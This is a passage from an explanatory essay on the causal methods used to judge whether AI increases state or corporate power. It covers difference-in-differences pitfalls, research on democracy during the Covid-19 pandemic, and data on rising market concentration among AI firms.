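Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* shows why passing this test proves little. Roth found 12 economics papers with event-study plots and suitable data, then calculated how large a steady divergence each paper's test could have missed. In the worst case, a divergence that the test would miss half the time produced an error larger than the effect the paper reported. With that divergence, the paper's 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

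A case with one period before the event and one after, both measured equally precisely, shows why. If the groups are diverging steadily and the event has no effect, the divergence is as hard to detect before the event as after it. If a test misses it half the time beforehand, researchers will detect it half the time afterwards and mistake it for an effect. That is ten times the 5% error rate they think they are accepting.

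Passing the test can even make the error worse. Suppose the true gap between exposed and unexposed countries is 0.00 in 2020, −0.01 in 2021 and −0.02 in 2022, and an event at the end of 2021 has no effect. With accurate data, a researcher who assumes parallel trends will report a false effect of −0.01. Now suppose a measurement error puts the 2021 gap at 0.00. The earlier trend looks flat, so the study passes the test, but the false effect doubles to −0.02. Roth found that in most of the 12 papers, the expected error was larger among results that passed the test than among all results.

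#### Putting bounds on the error

Instead of asking whether trends were parallel, a researcher can ask how far from parallel they would have to be to overturn the result. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes a method for this by Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth. It assumes that the divergence after the event was no more than M̄ times the largest divergence before it:

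|divergence after| ≤ M̄ × largest |divergence before|

Suppose the groups never diverged by more than 0.01 in a year before the event, and the estimated effect in the first year is −0.03. If M̄ is 1, the true effect is between −0.04 and −0.02. It could be zero only if M̄ is at least 3, meaning that other causes made the groups diverge at least three times as fast as they ever had before the event. In practice, the ranges are wider because the researcher must also allow for sampling error, and they grow in later years as the possible divergence accumulates.

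A single unusual year before the event can make these bounds very wide, so *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets researchers use the average earlier divergence instead of the largest. Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for groups that were already drifting apart steadily. It extends the earlier drift in a straight line and allows a limited departure from it (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026). This version suits a claim that AI accelerated an old trend, because it assumes the trend would have roughly continued without AI.

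Few published results pass this kind of test. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed 49 studies from three leading political science journals. In at least six, the earlier trends were clearly not parallel. Forty-two of the studies, including some of those six, had enough early data to calculate bounds. Under a newer estimation method, 28 of the 42 still had a statistically significant effect if trends were parallel. Only eight did when M̄ was set at 0.5, which allows changes in the divergence up to half as large as those seen before the event.

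The other 34 studies aren't necessarily wrong. Chiu and colleagues stress that most have too little data to distinguish a real effect from a modest difference in trends. But any similar study of AI and democracy would probably have the same problem, and fewer years of data.

Another common problem arises when countries adopt something at different times. Suppose country A buys facial recognition in 2015 and its score then falls by 0.01 every year, because the police keep finding new uses for it. Country B buys it at the end of 2020 and its score falls by 0.01 in 2021. The standard regression partly uses A as a comparison for B. Both scores fell by 0.01 in 2021, so that comparison shows no effect, even though the technology harmed both countries. Newer methods compare B only with countries that haven't adopted yet. When Chiu and colleagues used such a method, every estimate kept its original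 sign, but the number of studies without a significant effect rose from one to 12.

#### Letting each country react differently

Year fixed effects assume that a global change affects all countries equally, which is often false. A rise in the oil price, for example, makes Norway richer and Japan poorer. *Democracy in Decline* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2025) uses a method that drops this assumption. It estimates how the collapse of democracy affects a country's income, while most research in this field studies the opposite direction.

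The method, which Chan and Kwok published in 2022, starts with countries that stayed democratic throughout and extracts a few patterns, called common factors, that explain how their incomes moved together. For each country where democracy collapsed, it estimates how strongly income responds to each pattern and how far income departed from the predicted path after the collapse. It then averages those departures across countries. The method allows countries to have quite different trends before the collapse, as long as the differences come from responding to the same patterns with different strengths.

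Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt found that income per person was about 1.5% lower after a collapse, on average, and 4–6% lower after two decades. The average depends on how many patterns the method extracts. Under one definition of collapse, the estimated effect is a 2.1% loss with two patterns, a 1.5% loss with three, and a 0.1% gain with six. They rely on results that recur across many versions rather than choosing a preferred number.

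Parallel trends are no longer necessary, but the patterns from the comparison countries still have to be relevant to the others. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt point out that if only poor countries lost their democracies and only rich ones kept them, patterns from the rich countries would have little relevance to the poor ones. They test for this, and three of their five thresholds fail the test when they define collapse by the Liberal Democracy Index. A study of AI could have the same problem in reverse if the countries that use little AI are mostly poor and those that use a lot are mostly rich.

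### When AI reaches every country

The greatest difficulty with AI is that almost no country is without it, so researchers lack an unexposed group for comparison. Chatbots became available in much of the world within months, and even in countries that block them, citizens, companies and officials use some form of AI.

Researchers can instead compare countries by their degree of exposure. They replace the yes-or-no variable in the regression with a measure of exposure, Eᵢ, which takes effect once AI arrives:

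Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + β(Eᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Postₜ is 0 before the start date chosen for AI and 1 afterwards, and β is the extra change for each unit of exposure. Suppose exposure runs from 0 to 1, and democracy scores change as follows.

| Invented countries | Exposure | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily exposed | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| Lightly exposed | 0.2 | −0.02 |

The difference in scores is −0.03 and the difference in exposure is 0.6, so β = −0.03 / 0.6 = −0.05. This implies AI lowered scores by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 in the heavily exposed countries and by 0.01 in the lightly exposed ones. The year effects account for the remaining fall of 0.01 in both groups.

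These figures depend on the assumptions that each increase in exposure has the same effect and that lightly exposed countries would have reacted to heavy exposure the way heavily exposed countries did. The second assumption may be wrong if governments buy AI where they expect it to work. A government with a large secret police may buy facial recognition because it has enough officers to act on the results, while the same software would do little for a government without them. The effect among buyers would then be larger than the effect AI would have elsewhere.

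The measure of exposure should match the claim. For surveillance, it might be police spending on facial recognition, and for propaganda, the share of citizens who get their news online. The measure should also date from before the period under study. Beraja and colleagues found that unrest in China led governments to buy facial recognition. If the same happens elsewhere, a measure from 2024 would partly reflect how threatened each ruler felt in 2023, and rulers who feel threatened may restrict freedoms with or without AI.

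#### Exposure usually reflects older advantages

But measuring exposure early doesn't make it random. Countries with many data centres, engineers and well-equipped police forces had money and capable governments before they had much AI. These older advantages are confounders because they also affect how power develops.

The Medicaid example has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Only four of the 22 states that extended the programme in 2014 were in the South, compared with seven of the ten that never did. Southern states differ from others in many ways that affect death rates, so Baker and colleagues adjust for factors such as poverty and unemployment. A study of AI could likewise compare countries with similar incomes, state capacity and earlier democracy scores. But countries that match on all of these may also have similar exposure to AI, which would leave too little difference in exposure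 to study.

Parallel trends before AI wouldn't solve this either. In lecture slides on the method, Roth gives the example of two groups that react differently to recessions. Their trends can look parallel for years, then diverge when a recession comes. Interest rates rose in the year ChatGPT was released, which may have affected rich countries with large technology industries differently from poorer ones with foreign debts. In a comparison of more and less exposed countries, that difference could look like an effect of AI.

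Chiu and colleagues conclude that a strong study needs the treatment to be assigned almost by chance. For AI, differences in language might come close to this. Chatbots work better in languages with a lot of text online, so two countries with similar incomes and governments could have had useful chatbots at different times because their citizens speak different languages. Researchers could also compare districts within one country, since these share a national government and much of their history. Such a study could show whether cameras reduced protests in the districts that had them, but not whether the ruler's hold on the whole country grew.

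#### Effects that cross borders

Difference-in-differences assumes that what happens to one country doesn't affect the others. This assumption often fails for AI. A government can buy surveillance software from abroad, and fake videos made in one country can reach voters in another. If AI developed in the heavily exposed countries also harms democracy in the lightly exposed ones, democracy declines in both groups and the estimate of AI's effect is too small.

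For power between states, the comparison can instead overstate AI's effect. Suppose two states each have half of a market, and AI shifts five percentage points of market share from the less exposed state to the more exposed one. The difference-in-differences estimate is 5 − (−5) = 10 points, twice the more exposed state's gain, because the less exposed state's loss is also an effect of AI. Studies that compare firms competing for the same customers have the same problem.

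Researchers can sometimes reduce these errors by choosing comparison countries that trade little with the exposed ones, or by measuring the links between countries and including them in the model. Chiu and colleagues note that dealing with spillovers still requires strong assumptions about how they spread. The countries with the fewest links to the leading AI users are also likely to be the least similar to them.

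#### Effects that every country shares

In the exposure example, scores fell by 0.01 in both groups for reasons unrelated to their exposure. That fall could be a decline that began before AI, or an effect of AI that reached all countries equally, perhaps because cheap propaganda spread everywhere. The year effects absorb both, so we can't tell them apart with this design.

Missing the effect that all countries share matters little for storms, because a hurricane in Fiji has almost no effect on politics in Iceland. For AI, the shared part could be most of the effect. If AI lowered every country's democracy score by 0.10, whatever its measured exposure, an exposure design would estimate zero effect. The same would happen if AI strengthened all rulers by making their threats more believable, even in countries whose police had not yet bought any AI software.

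An interrupted time series can detect a decline in democracy that all countries share, but it can't identify the cause. If democracy declined faster after AI arrived, and at the same rate in heavily and lightly exposed countries, a researcher couldn't tell whether AI was the cause from either the time series or a comparison of the two groups, and would have to study how rulers had gained power.

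## A test case: democracy during the Covid-19 pandemic

Researchers studying Covid-19's effect on democracy had no unexposed countries for comparison, and they had to account for a decline that had begun before the pandemic. Governments almost everywhere also took exceptional powers at the same time. At least 125 declared a state of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

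A ruler who ended 2020 with more power might have gained it because of the pandemic, or might have gained it anyway. To find out which, some researchers counted what governments did in the name of the pandemic. Others asked whether individual power grabs would have happened without the pandemic.

### Counting violations

In *Pandemic backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) built an index of how far governments violated democratic standards in their response to Covid-19. Many later studies use the index, according to *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research.

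The standards come from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 173 states have ratified. It lets a government suspend some rights in an emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires and without discriminating. It never permits torture or slavery. A lockdown therefore counts as a violation only if it is indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. Postponing an election doesn't count as a violation, because it isn't always clear how to hold one safely in a pandemic.

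The index covers 144 countries and seven types of violation. The table gives the number of countries with each type between March and December 2020.

| Violation | Countries |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 |
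| Widespread abuse by police or soldiers enforcing the rules | 6 |

Research assistants answered 15 questions about each country and recorded their reasons, using official documents, news reports and the work of monitoring groups. Based on these answers, each country received 0 to 3 points for each type of violation, except the missing time limit, which has a maximum of 2. The index is the country's total points divided by 20, the maximum.

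The average was 0.20, and 14 countries had no violations. Autocracies generally did worse, but democracies committed violations too. Kolvani, Pillai and colleagues (2020), who worked on the same project, put 32 countries in the worst category, including ten democracies.

Some leaders defended harsh measures as necessary to save lives. Edgell and colleagues tested this by comparing violations with reported Covid-19 deaths in 138 countries, adjusting for health spending, population age, earlier deaths and the level of democracy before the pandemic. They found no significant relationship, but their estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with anything from about 26% fewer reported deaths over three months to about 17% more for a country that scored 0.20 higher on the index. It also combines opposite patterns, since violations were associated with more deaths from July to September and fewer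 from October to December.

Governments that restricted the media reported fewer Covid-19 deaths, and Edgell and colleagues suspect that these governments hid some. Turkmenistan, for example, reported few or no deaths for long periods. But governments that restricted the media also recorded fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the average of the previous five years. A government can't lower that count by blaming another disease, so hidden Covid-19 deaths may be only part of the explanation.

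The reverse relationship, between deaths and later violations, is more informative about what caused the violations. Deaths in one quarter didn't predict a country's score in the next. If the disease had pushed governments into violations, the hardest-hit countries should have committed more of them. This suggests that politics mattered more than the severity of the outbreak, although governments may have been reacting to deaths they feared rather than deaths that had already happened.

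The index doesn't fully separate new restrictions on the media from old ones, which is a serious flaw for this test. For most questions, coders counted a measure only if the government had introduced it in response to Covid-19. But a pilot study showed that coders couldn't distinguish pandemic restrictions on the media from general ones, so for some media questions they considered the overall state of press freedom. A government that had censored newspapers since 2010 could therefore score badly in 2020 without having changed anything.

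### Sorting power grabs by cause

*Pandemic power grab* uses Ukraine to show how much this can matter. The coders recorded no violations there in five categories, a minor one for discrimination and a major one for the media. They recorded the major violation after councils in two cities kept independent journalists out of their meetings, but they also wrote that emergency measures had not affected media freedom. Ukraine scored 4 points out of 20, or 0.20, the same as the world average. With a zero for the media, it would have scored 0.05.

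Guasti and Buštíková therefore began with the Liberal Democracy Index, which measures democracy in general. Between 2018 and 2021, scores fell in most European countries, though usually by a negligible amount, and rose in twelve. Slovenia, Poland and Greece declined most, while Moldova, Romania, Ukraine, Malta and Slovakia were among those that improved most. Over the whole decade, most countries either stayed where they were or continued a trend that had begun well before the pandemic.

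They also found that government censorship in 2018 strongly predicted pandemic violations in 2020 and 2021, as did perceptions of corruption before the pandemic. They conclude that violations of media freedom were only loosely related to the pandemic, if at all. The finding about censorship is weaker evidence than it looks. The index partly measures censorship that already existed, so we would expect it to correlate with earlier censorship whether or not the pandemic made censorship worse. A better test would be to compare how fast censorship increased before and after March 2020.

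In the more original part of the study, Guasti and Buštíková examined particular events in Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. These countries had similar levels of development, and all had some violations, but not extreme ones. Guasti and Buštíková asked whether governments there had become less accountable to voters, to courts and parliaments, or to the media and civic groups, and whether the pandemic was the reason.

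| Event | Attribution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary's emergency law, March 2020 | Due to the pandemic | The pandemic gave the government grounds to rule by decree |
| Poland's presidential election, 2020 | Due to the pandemic | Restrictions hampered the challengers' campaigns but not the president's |
| Purchase of the Polish newspaper group Polska Press by a state-controlled oil company | During the pandemic | The ruling party had long been preparing for the 2023 elections |
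| Hungary's 2021 law against LGBTQ content in schools | During the pandemic | The government had been targeting sexual minorities since before 2019 |

Hungary and Poland were the only cases of decline that they attributed directly to the pandemic. Hungary's law let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree, with no end date and no need for parliament to keep renewing the emergency. It also allowed prosecutors to seek prison sentences for people who spread false information. In Poland, President Andrzej Duda won re-election with 51% of the vote after travelling the country while pandemic rules limited his opponents' campaigns. The government had also tried to bypass the electoral authority and arrange a postal vote, then delayed the election without a proper legal basis.

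Guasti and Buštíková attribute to the pandemic only the extra advantage that the restrictions gave the president, not the advantages any sitting president has over a challenger. We can't tell whether this extra advantage was enough to decide such a close election.

### Following the money

Neither index measures who receives public money. During the pandemic, governments spent much more, in a hurry and with less oversight. Guasti and Buštíková call this the "pandemic heist" and argue that it gave rulers their best opportunity to gain power.

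In Hungary, the share of state contracts awarded without competitive bidding rose from 19% before the pandemic to 41% during it, and firms close to the government won contracts this way. Poland passed a law in March 2020 that shielded officials from prosecution for breaking rules while buying pandemic supplies in the public interest. Hungary also redirected money away from opposition-run towns. The town of Göd, which has a large Samsung factory, stood to lose 10% of its yearly budget when the government put the factory site in a special economic zone and sent its taxes to the county.

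The rise from 19% to 41% is a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't establish the cause. Any government that needs masks within a week will skip some tenders, so part of the rise would have happened under an honest government too. To show that the rise strengthened the ruling party, a researcher would need to know how much more of the money went to the party's allies than before 2020, and whether the same happened in countries where rulers had no such plans.

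The Polish evidence is better because it compares towns under the same government during the same crisis. Guasti and Buštíková cite a study by Flis and Swianiewicz (2021) of a relief fund for local investment. Nearly all towns whose mayors belonged to the ruling party received money, and half received it twice, while most towns with opposition mayors got nothing in either round. Matuszak and colleagues (2022) also found that towns with mayors from the ruling coalition were more likely to receive money from the fund in its second and third rounds.

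Even this doesn't show that the pandemic caused the favouritism. If the ruling party had always given its own towns twice as much as the others, the pandemic would have changed only the size of the budget. The party's towns would still have received extra money because of the pandemic, which could help it win elections. Earlier corruption would then also be part of the explanation, as Guasti and Buštíková accept.

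Czechia and Slovakia also had problems with procurement, but the political results differed. The Czech ruling party, ANO, pushed through a tax reform that weakened local governments, then lost the 2021 election to parties that inherited the new powers. Slovakia's prime minister, Igor Matovič, resigned after buying Russian vaccines without telling his coalition partners.

### How far the reasoning holds

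A small average change can be misleading because opposite effects in different countries can cancel out. The pandemic seems to have strengthened Orbán in Hungary, but it helped end Matovič's time in office in Slovakia, and some Czech opposition parties campaigned on pandemic fraud.

The same can happen within a country. Slovakia's score improved largely because voters removed a corruption-tainted party in February 2020, just before the pandemic arrived. Suppose the change of government raised the score by 0.05 and the pandemic lowered it by 0.02. The score would rise by 0.03, and the pandemic would appear to have done no harm. Starting from 2018 makes this problem worse, because the comparison includes almost two years of events before Covid-19.

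Without an unaffected group for comparison, even a country whose score didn't change is hard to interpret. Protests for democracy in Central and Eastern Europe had been at their highest level since the fall of communism. If limits on public gatherings stopped those protests from winning reforms in 2020, the pandemic prevented an improvement that a flat score wouldn't show.

The evidence about older plans also doesn't settle whether a change passes the but-for test, meaning that it would not have happened without the pandemic. Guasti and Buštíková are looking for changes that pass this test, but in several cases their evidence is that the government already had the policy in mind. Such a government may have wanted the policy for years and succeeded only when the crisis made it possible.

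In October 2020 Poland's Constitutional Court, which was largely under government control, effectively banned abortion. Guasti and Buštíková classify Poland's decline as mostly a continuation of earlier trends, though they also suggest that the government may have seen the pandemic as an opportunity. More than 400,000 people protested in 410 places despite the restrictions, so if the government hoped to avoid a reaction, it failed. But if fear of even larger protests had held the government back in earlier years, the ruling would not have come when it did without the pandemic. To settle this, a researcher would need evidence of why the court hadn't ruled sooner.

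Attributing Hungary's emergency law to the pandemic has the opposite weakness. Czechia and Slovakia faced the same virus without passing such a law, and their constitutional courts struck down some of their governments' restrictions. Hungary's government had spent ten years weakening the institutions that might have blocked the law. The law therefore seems to have resulted from an interaction between the pandemic and the earlier decline. Under the but-for test, it is equally correct to say that the law was due to the pandemic or that it was due to the earlier decline.

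So the study makes a good case that most of these power grabs had roots in earlier politics, but its evidence doesn't justify the stronger conclusion that the pandemic made almost no difference to them.

### Italy and Poland

If the earlier decline mattered so much, the same crisis should have affected healthy and damaged democracies differently. *Democratic backsliding and resilience in extraordinary times* (Cassani, Panaro and colleagues, 2023) compared Italy and Poland to find out what protects a country from backsliding. Other researchers had argued that a constitution with clear limits on emergency powers is the best protection, but these two countries seemed to show the reverse.

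Italy's constitution doesn't mention a state of emergency. An ordinary law lets the government declare one for 12 months and renew it for another 12. However, any emergency decree with the force of law lapses after 60 days unless parliament approves it. Poland's constitution is much more detailed. It provides for a state of natural disaster, which by law can include an epidemic. The government can declare one for at most 30 days and needs the lower house's consent to extend it. Yet between 2019 and 2021, democracy declined clearly in Poland and only slightly in Italy.

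Cassani and colleagues attribute this to the state of democracy before the pandemic and to the government's loyalty to democratic rules. Poland's government had already weakened the institutions that should have held it to the constitution, so it could get around the emergency rules. Italy's government had more opportunity to abuse its powers but didn't do so. Cassani and colleagues conclude that a crisis speeds up a democratic decline already under way rather than starting a new one.

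Comparing two countries can't show which of these explanations matters more, because Italy had both the stronger institutions and the more loyal government. The loyalty argument is also partly circular. Cassani and colleagues examined how loyal each government was during the pandemic, and a government that uses a crisis to weaken democracy will look disloyal for that reason. Evidence of loyalty from before 2020 would test the argument better.

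Calling Covid-19 a "catalyst" is also a stronger claim about Poland than Guasti and Buštíková make. It implies that Poland declined faster than it would have without the pandemic, whereas Guasti and Buštíková, who also use V-Dem data, see a continuation of the earlier trend and no abrupt turn. A lower score in 2021 than in 2019 fits both accounts, so choosing between them would require projecting Poland's pre-pandemic trend forward.

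Evidence from more countries supports the idea that the earlier trend changed the effect of emergency measures. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* examined derogations, the formal notices by which states suspend some of their treaty obligations. Derogations helped limit abuses in countries where democracy wasn't already declining, but didn't always do so where it was.

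### What lasted after the emergency

Many of the violations were temporary. Kolvani and colleagues found that 44 countries had fewer violations by the last quarter of 2020 than at the start of the pandemic, and that legislatures that governments had suspended or dissolved were meeting again in nine. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 83 countries had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, compared with 48 a year earlier. Courts and parliaments in many democracies had forced governments to weaken or withdraw measures, including some that were useful against the virus.

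Elections followed a similar pattern. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. Most of the disruption came in the first few months.

However, a falling number of violations doesn't prove that rulers gave up the powers they had gained. The index generally counts measures that governments justify by citing Covid-19. If a government stops mentioning the virus and puts the same power into an ordinary law, the violation can disappear from the data while the power remains. It is also hard to say when an emergency has ended. In Hungary, for example, the government declared a second one in November 2020, this time with an end date, and again gained the power to rule by decree on many subjects.

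The changes could also have lasted if people had become used to strong leaders and fewer freedoms. For *Pandemics meet democracy*, Amat, Arenas and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Spain eight times between January 2020 and January 2024, returning to many of the same people. The first survey took place just before the pandemic and the second during the first lockdown, in March 2020.

Support for leaving decisions to experts rose by about 10% between those two surveys and was still well above its original level four years later. The share of people who ranked competence as a politician's most important quality rose by about seven percentage points, the share who chose honesty fell by about ten, and both changes lasted.

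From March 2020, Amat and colleagues asked people whether they would accept limits on individual liberty to stop a threat, chosen at random from the coronavirus, climate change and international terrorism. At first, people were much more willing to give up freedoms to stop the coronavirus than to stop the other two. This difference had disappeared by 2022, and by January 2024 people were less willing to give up freedoms for the coronavirus than for the other threats. Support for uniting behind a strong leader followed the same pattern, though less sharply.

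The sudden rise in support for experts is good evidence that the pandemic had an effect, because little else in Spain could have changed so many minds in two months. It is harder to say why that support lasted. Amat and colleagues suggest that political parties may have adopted the new preference and reinforced it, but other events in those four years could also have reinforced it. The experiment on freedom began only in March 2020, so it shows how Covid-19 compared with other threats, but not whether Spaniards valued freedom as much in 2024 as they had in 2019. These opinions also do not show who held power, although they suggest that Spanish politicians could not have counted on lasting support for emergency rule.

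### Emergencies as symptom and cause

Because the pandemic affected everyone at once, older emergencies offer a useful comparison. Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, only some of which declared states of emergency. The first version of their study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The second, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), found that they were 75% more likely to.

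These are relative figures. If 2 in every 100 democracies began to decline in an ordinary year (an invented number), a 59% increase would bring that to about 3.2 and a 75% increase to 3.5, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. Both versions cover the same number of countries over the same years, so the gap between them must come from changes in the data or the analysis. That is a reason to treat both figures as approximate, particularly since the first version included only 54 cases of decline.

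Lührmann and Rooney describe the first results for a general audience in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They accounted for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality. They report that when a decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86% of cases. Without the collapse rate for declines that had no emergency, this figure doesn't show whether emergencies make collapse more likely.

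An emergency gives a leader new powers and a respectable reason to use them, so it can plausibly cause democratic decline. But governments are also more likely to declare emergencies in unstable times, as Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge, and instability can damage democracy by itself. Violent unrest, for example, would then confound the relationship between emergencies and decline.

A further problem is that leaders who already want to dismantle democracy are more likely to declare an emergency, as Lührmann and Rooney note. For such a leader, the emergency is a means to power, or in causal terms a mediator between the wish for power and the result. Preventing the emergency would help only if the leader had no other means that worked as well. In Turkey, for example, President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, and the government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed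 more than 140,000 from their jobs. The emergency clearly made this easier, but the 75% figure doesn't show how much of it Erdoğan could have done under ordinary law.

That is why Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which is a sign of illness and may also make the patient worse. One way to separate sign from cause is to look at emergencies that leaders had less freedom to choose. Peltz did this for established democracies between 1973 and 2018 in *The abuse of emergency provisions*. Democratic decline was linked to emergencies that governments declared over domestic, man-made events, but not to those that followed natural disasters.

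If emergency powers were dangerous whoever held them, we would expect some decline after natural disasters too. Peltz's result therefore suggests that much of the link between emergencies and democratic decline comes from the political conditions in which leaders declare them. The result isn't conclusive, because powers granted after an earthquake may be narrower or shorter-lived than those granted after a riot. It also covers only established democracies, whereas the storm study found its effect on islands that included many weaker ones. An Israel Democracy Institute summary of a 2026 study of five countries concludes, much as Cassani and colleagues do, that emergencies can speed up a decline already under way but don't inevitably do so.

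### Asking the same questions about AI

The pandemic research suggests a way to investigate whether AI caused a particular gain in power, even when every country and firm has the technology.

**Was the step planned earlier?** Suppose a government starts using AI in 2024 to identify everyone who attends a protest. Budget requests, draft laws and earlier purchases may show that the police had wanted to do this since 2012. The motive would then predate AI, but AI could still matter, just as the pandemic mattered in Poland even though the plan there was older. The researcher also has to find out why the plan hadn't succeeded. If the police had thousands of hours of video and too few officers to watch it, AI may have removed the obstacle. If a court had blocked the plan and the ruler then replaced the judges, the change of judges is a better explanation.

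The best evidence on whether a power grab needed AI comes from rulers or firms that wanted the same thing and didn't have AI. If they achieved it just as often with informers, or by buying their rivals, AI was probably unnecessary. The comparison must include failed attempts. In 2020, a proposal to restrict abortion lost by one vote in Slovakia's parliament, and the Czech government dropped a plan to exclude infected and quarantined people from voting. A list of only successful power grabs would leave out both and make the pandemic look more useful to rulers than it was. A list of only the governments that AI has helped would overstate AI's usefulness in the same way.

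**Did it outlast the means?** AI as a whole is unlikely to disappear, but a particular government or firm can lose access to it. Suppose sanctions cut a government off from its supplier of surveillance software. If protests soon return to their old size, the government's advantage probably depended on the software. If they stay small, the police may have used the software to find and imprison the organisers, so its effect lasted after access ended, or the software may never have made much difference. Arrest and court records could show which explanation is right by revealing how the police identified the people they jailed.

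## How much of AI developers' power predates AI

Microsoft was already one of the world's most valuable companies in the 1990s, while Anthropic was founded in 2021. The firms that build AI and supply its chips and computing therefore didn't all become powerful for the same reason. To estimate how much of their power comes from AI, a researcher needs to know whether large firms were already gaining on the rest of the economy, where today's AI leaders stood before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and what has changed since.

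### A century of rising concentration

Large firms' share of American business has been growing for about a hundred years. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses statistics that the US tax authority has published since 1918, which group businesses by size. The largest 0.1% of corporations held 47% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88% by 2018, a rise of about half a percentage point a year. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

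Other researchers have attributed rising concentration to economies of scale in new technology, weak antitrust enforcement, demographic change and low interest rates. Kwon and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, but they argue that a full account has to cover the whole century and explain why the timing differed between industries. In a 2021 version of the study, they found that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and at about the time they invested. AI requires a lot of both, so it could be the latest case of an old process. People have mistaken old trends for new ones before, and a committee on the American economy remarked in 1929 that "each generation believes itself to be on the verge of a new economic era".

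But this trend is a poor baseline for AI developers. The largest 0.1% is roughly 5,000 businesses, while the debate about AI concerns perhaps twenty. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of the very largest firms tend to find weaker trends. A share of 88% also can't keep rising at the old pace for long. And the data measure size rather than market power; profits as a percentage of sales showed no lasting trend over the century.

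Stock market data cover a longer period. *In the Shadows of Giants* (Edwards and Didio, 2026) tracks the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies weighted by market value. The ten largest in June 2025 made up almost 40% of the index, almost exactly the same share as the ten largest in June 1965. The top ten's share fell by about nine percentage points in each of the two decades after 1965, changed little for the next thirty years, and then rose by 20 points between 2015 and 2025.

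How much concentration we would expect without AI depends on which baseline we use. The growth of large firms in general suggests some further concentration. But the share held by the ten largest firms showed no upward trend for fifty years, until about 2015, which was well before chatbots but after deep learning took off.

The 1965 leaders also show that dominance may not last. All ten, including AT&T, General Motors and Eastman Kodak, now make up a much smaller part of the index or have left it, and three went through bankruptcy. None of the ten largest companies of 2025 was in the index in 1965.

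### Where the AI leaders stood before ChatGPT

Most of the companies that lead in AI today already dominated another market in 2022. Google had a monopoly in search, which a court later ruled it had maintained illegally. Google and Meta were the two largest online advertising companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran the largest cloud-computing businesses, which rent computers and storage to other firms. Nvidia made most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that researchers used to train neural networks.

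These positions also came with data. World Commerce Review's *Big techs' AI empire* lists the products that can supply it, including Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp for Meta; Gmail, Maps and Search for Google; and LinkedIn and Bing for Microsoft. All of these products had many users before ChatGPT.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that in 2023 the three largest cloud providers had 74% of the world market and Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market. These figures are slightly too late for a baseline, but cloud networks and chip designs take years to build, so the shares had probably not changed much in one year. The cloud figure is less certain because *Artificial Intelligence* gives the cloud market an HHI of 1,410, while three firms with 74% between them would produce an HHI of at least 1,825. The two sources must cover different markets or different years.

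Nvidia shows how a company can gain a lot of power without gaining market share. It had 90% of the GPU market in 2023 and, according to Stead and Hobbs, 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. These markets aren't identical, but the figures don't suggest that the AI boom increased Nvidia's share. The market itself grew, and *NVIDIA-Aktie verliert deutlich* reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $46.7 billion to $96.2 billion in a year. A firm that supplies nearly all of a product gains power when what gamers and researchers wanted becomes something governments and the largest companies think they can't do without.

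Most of this gain depended on both Nvidia's earlier lead and AI, so the but-for test would count both as causes. Nvidia would still have dominated its market without AI, but that market would have been much smaller. If Nvidia had not already been ahead, the demand for AI chips would have enriched another firm or several.

### The ten largest stocks since 2015

The ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 is the figure people cite most often as evidence that AI concentrates power. The table combines data from Frawley's *The 'Great Narrowing'* (2026) for 2015 and 2025, S&P Global (2023) for 2021 and 2022, and finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026) for November 2026.

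| Date | Share of the ten largest |
|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 19% |
| End of 2021 | 29.9% |
| End of 2022 | 24% |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% |
| 2 November 2026 | 39% |

Measured from the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, the ten largest stocks' share of the index rose by 15 percentage points. But 2022 was an unusually bad year for large technology companies. Inflation and interest rates rose, and the ten largest stocks lost 37% of their value while the index lost about 20%. A return to the previous year's level would have raised their share by 6 points even without AI.

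Projecting the earlier trend doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends almost entirely on one year.

| Assumption about a world without generative AI | Expected share in November 2026 | Left for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at the 2015–2021 rate | 39% | 0 points |
| The share stays at its 2021 level | 30% | 9 points |
| Growth continues at the 2015–2022 rate | 27% | 12 points |
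| The share stays at its 2022 level | 24% | 15 points |

The first row probably understates AI's effect. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so past growth in a company's share of the market is little reason to expect more. The last row overstates AI's effect by including the recovery from 2022. The middle rows seem more reasonable, but the data don't rule out the others.

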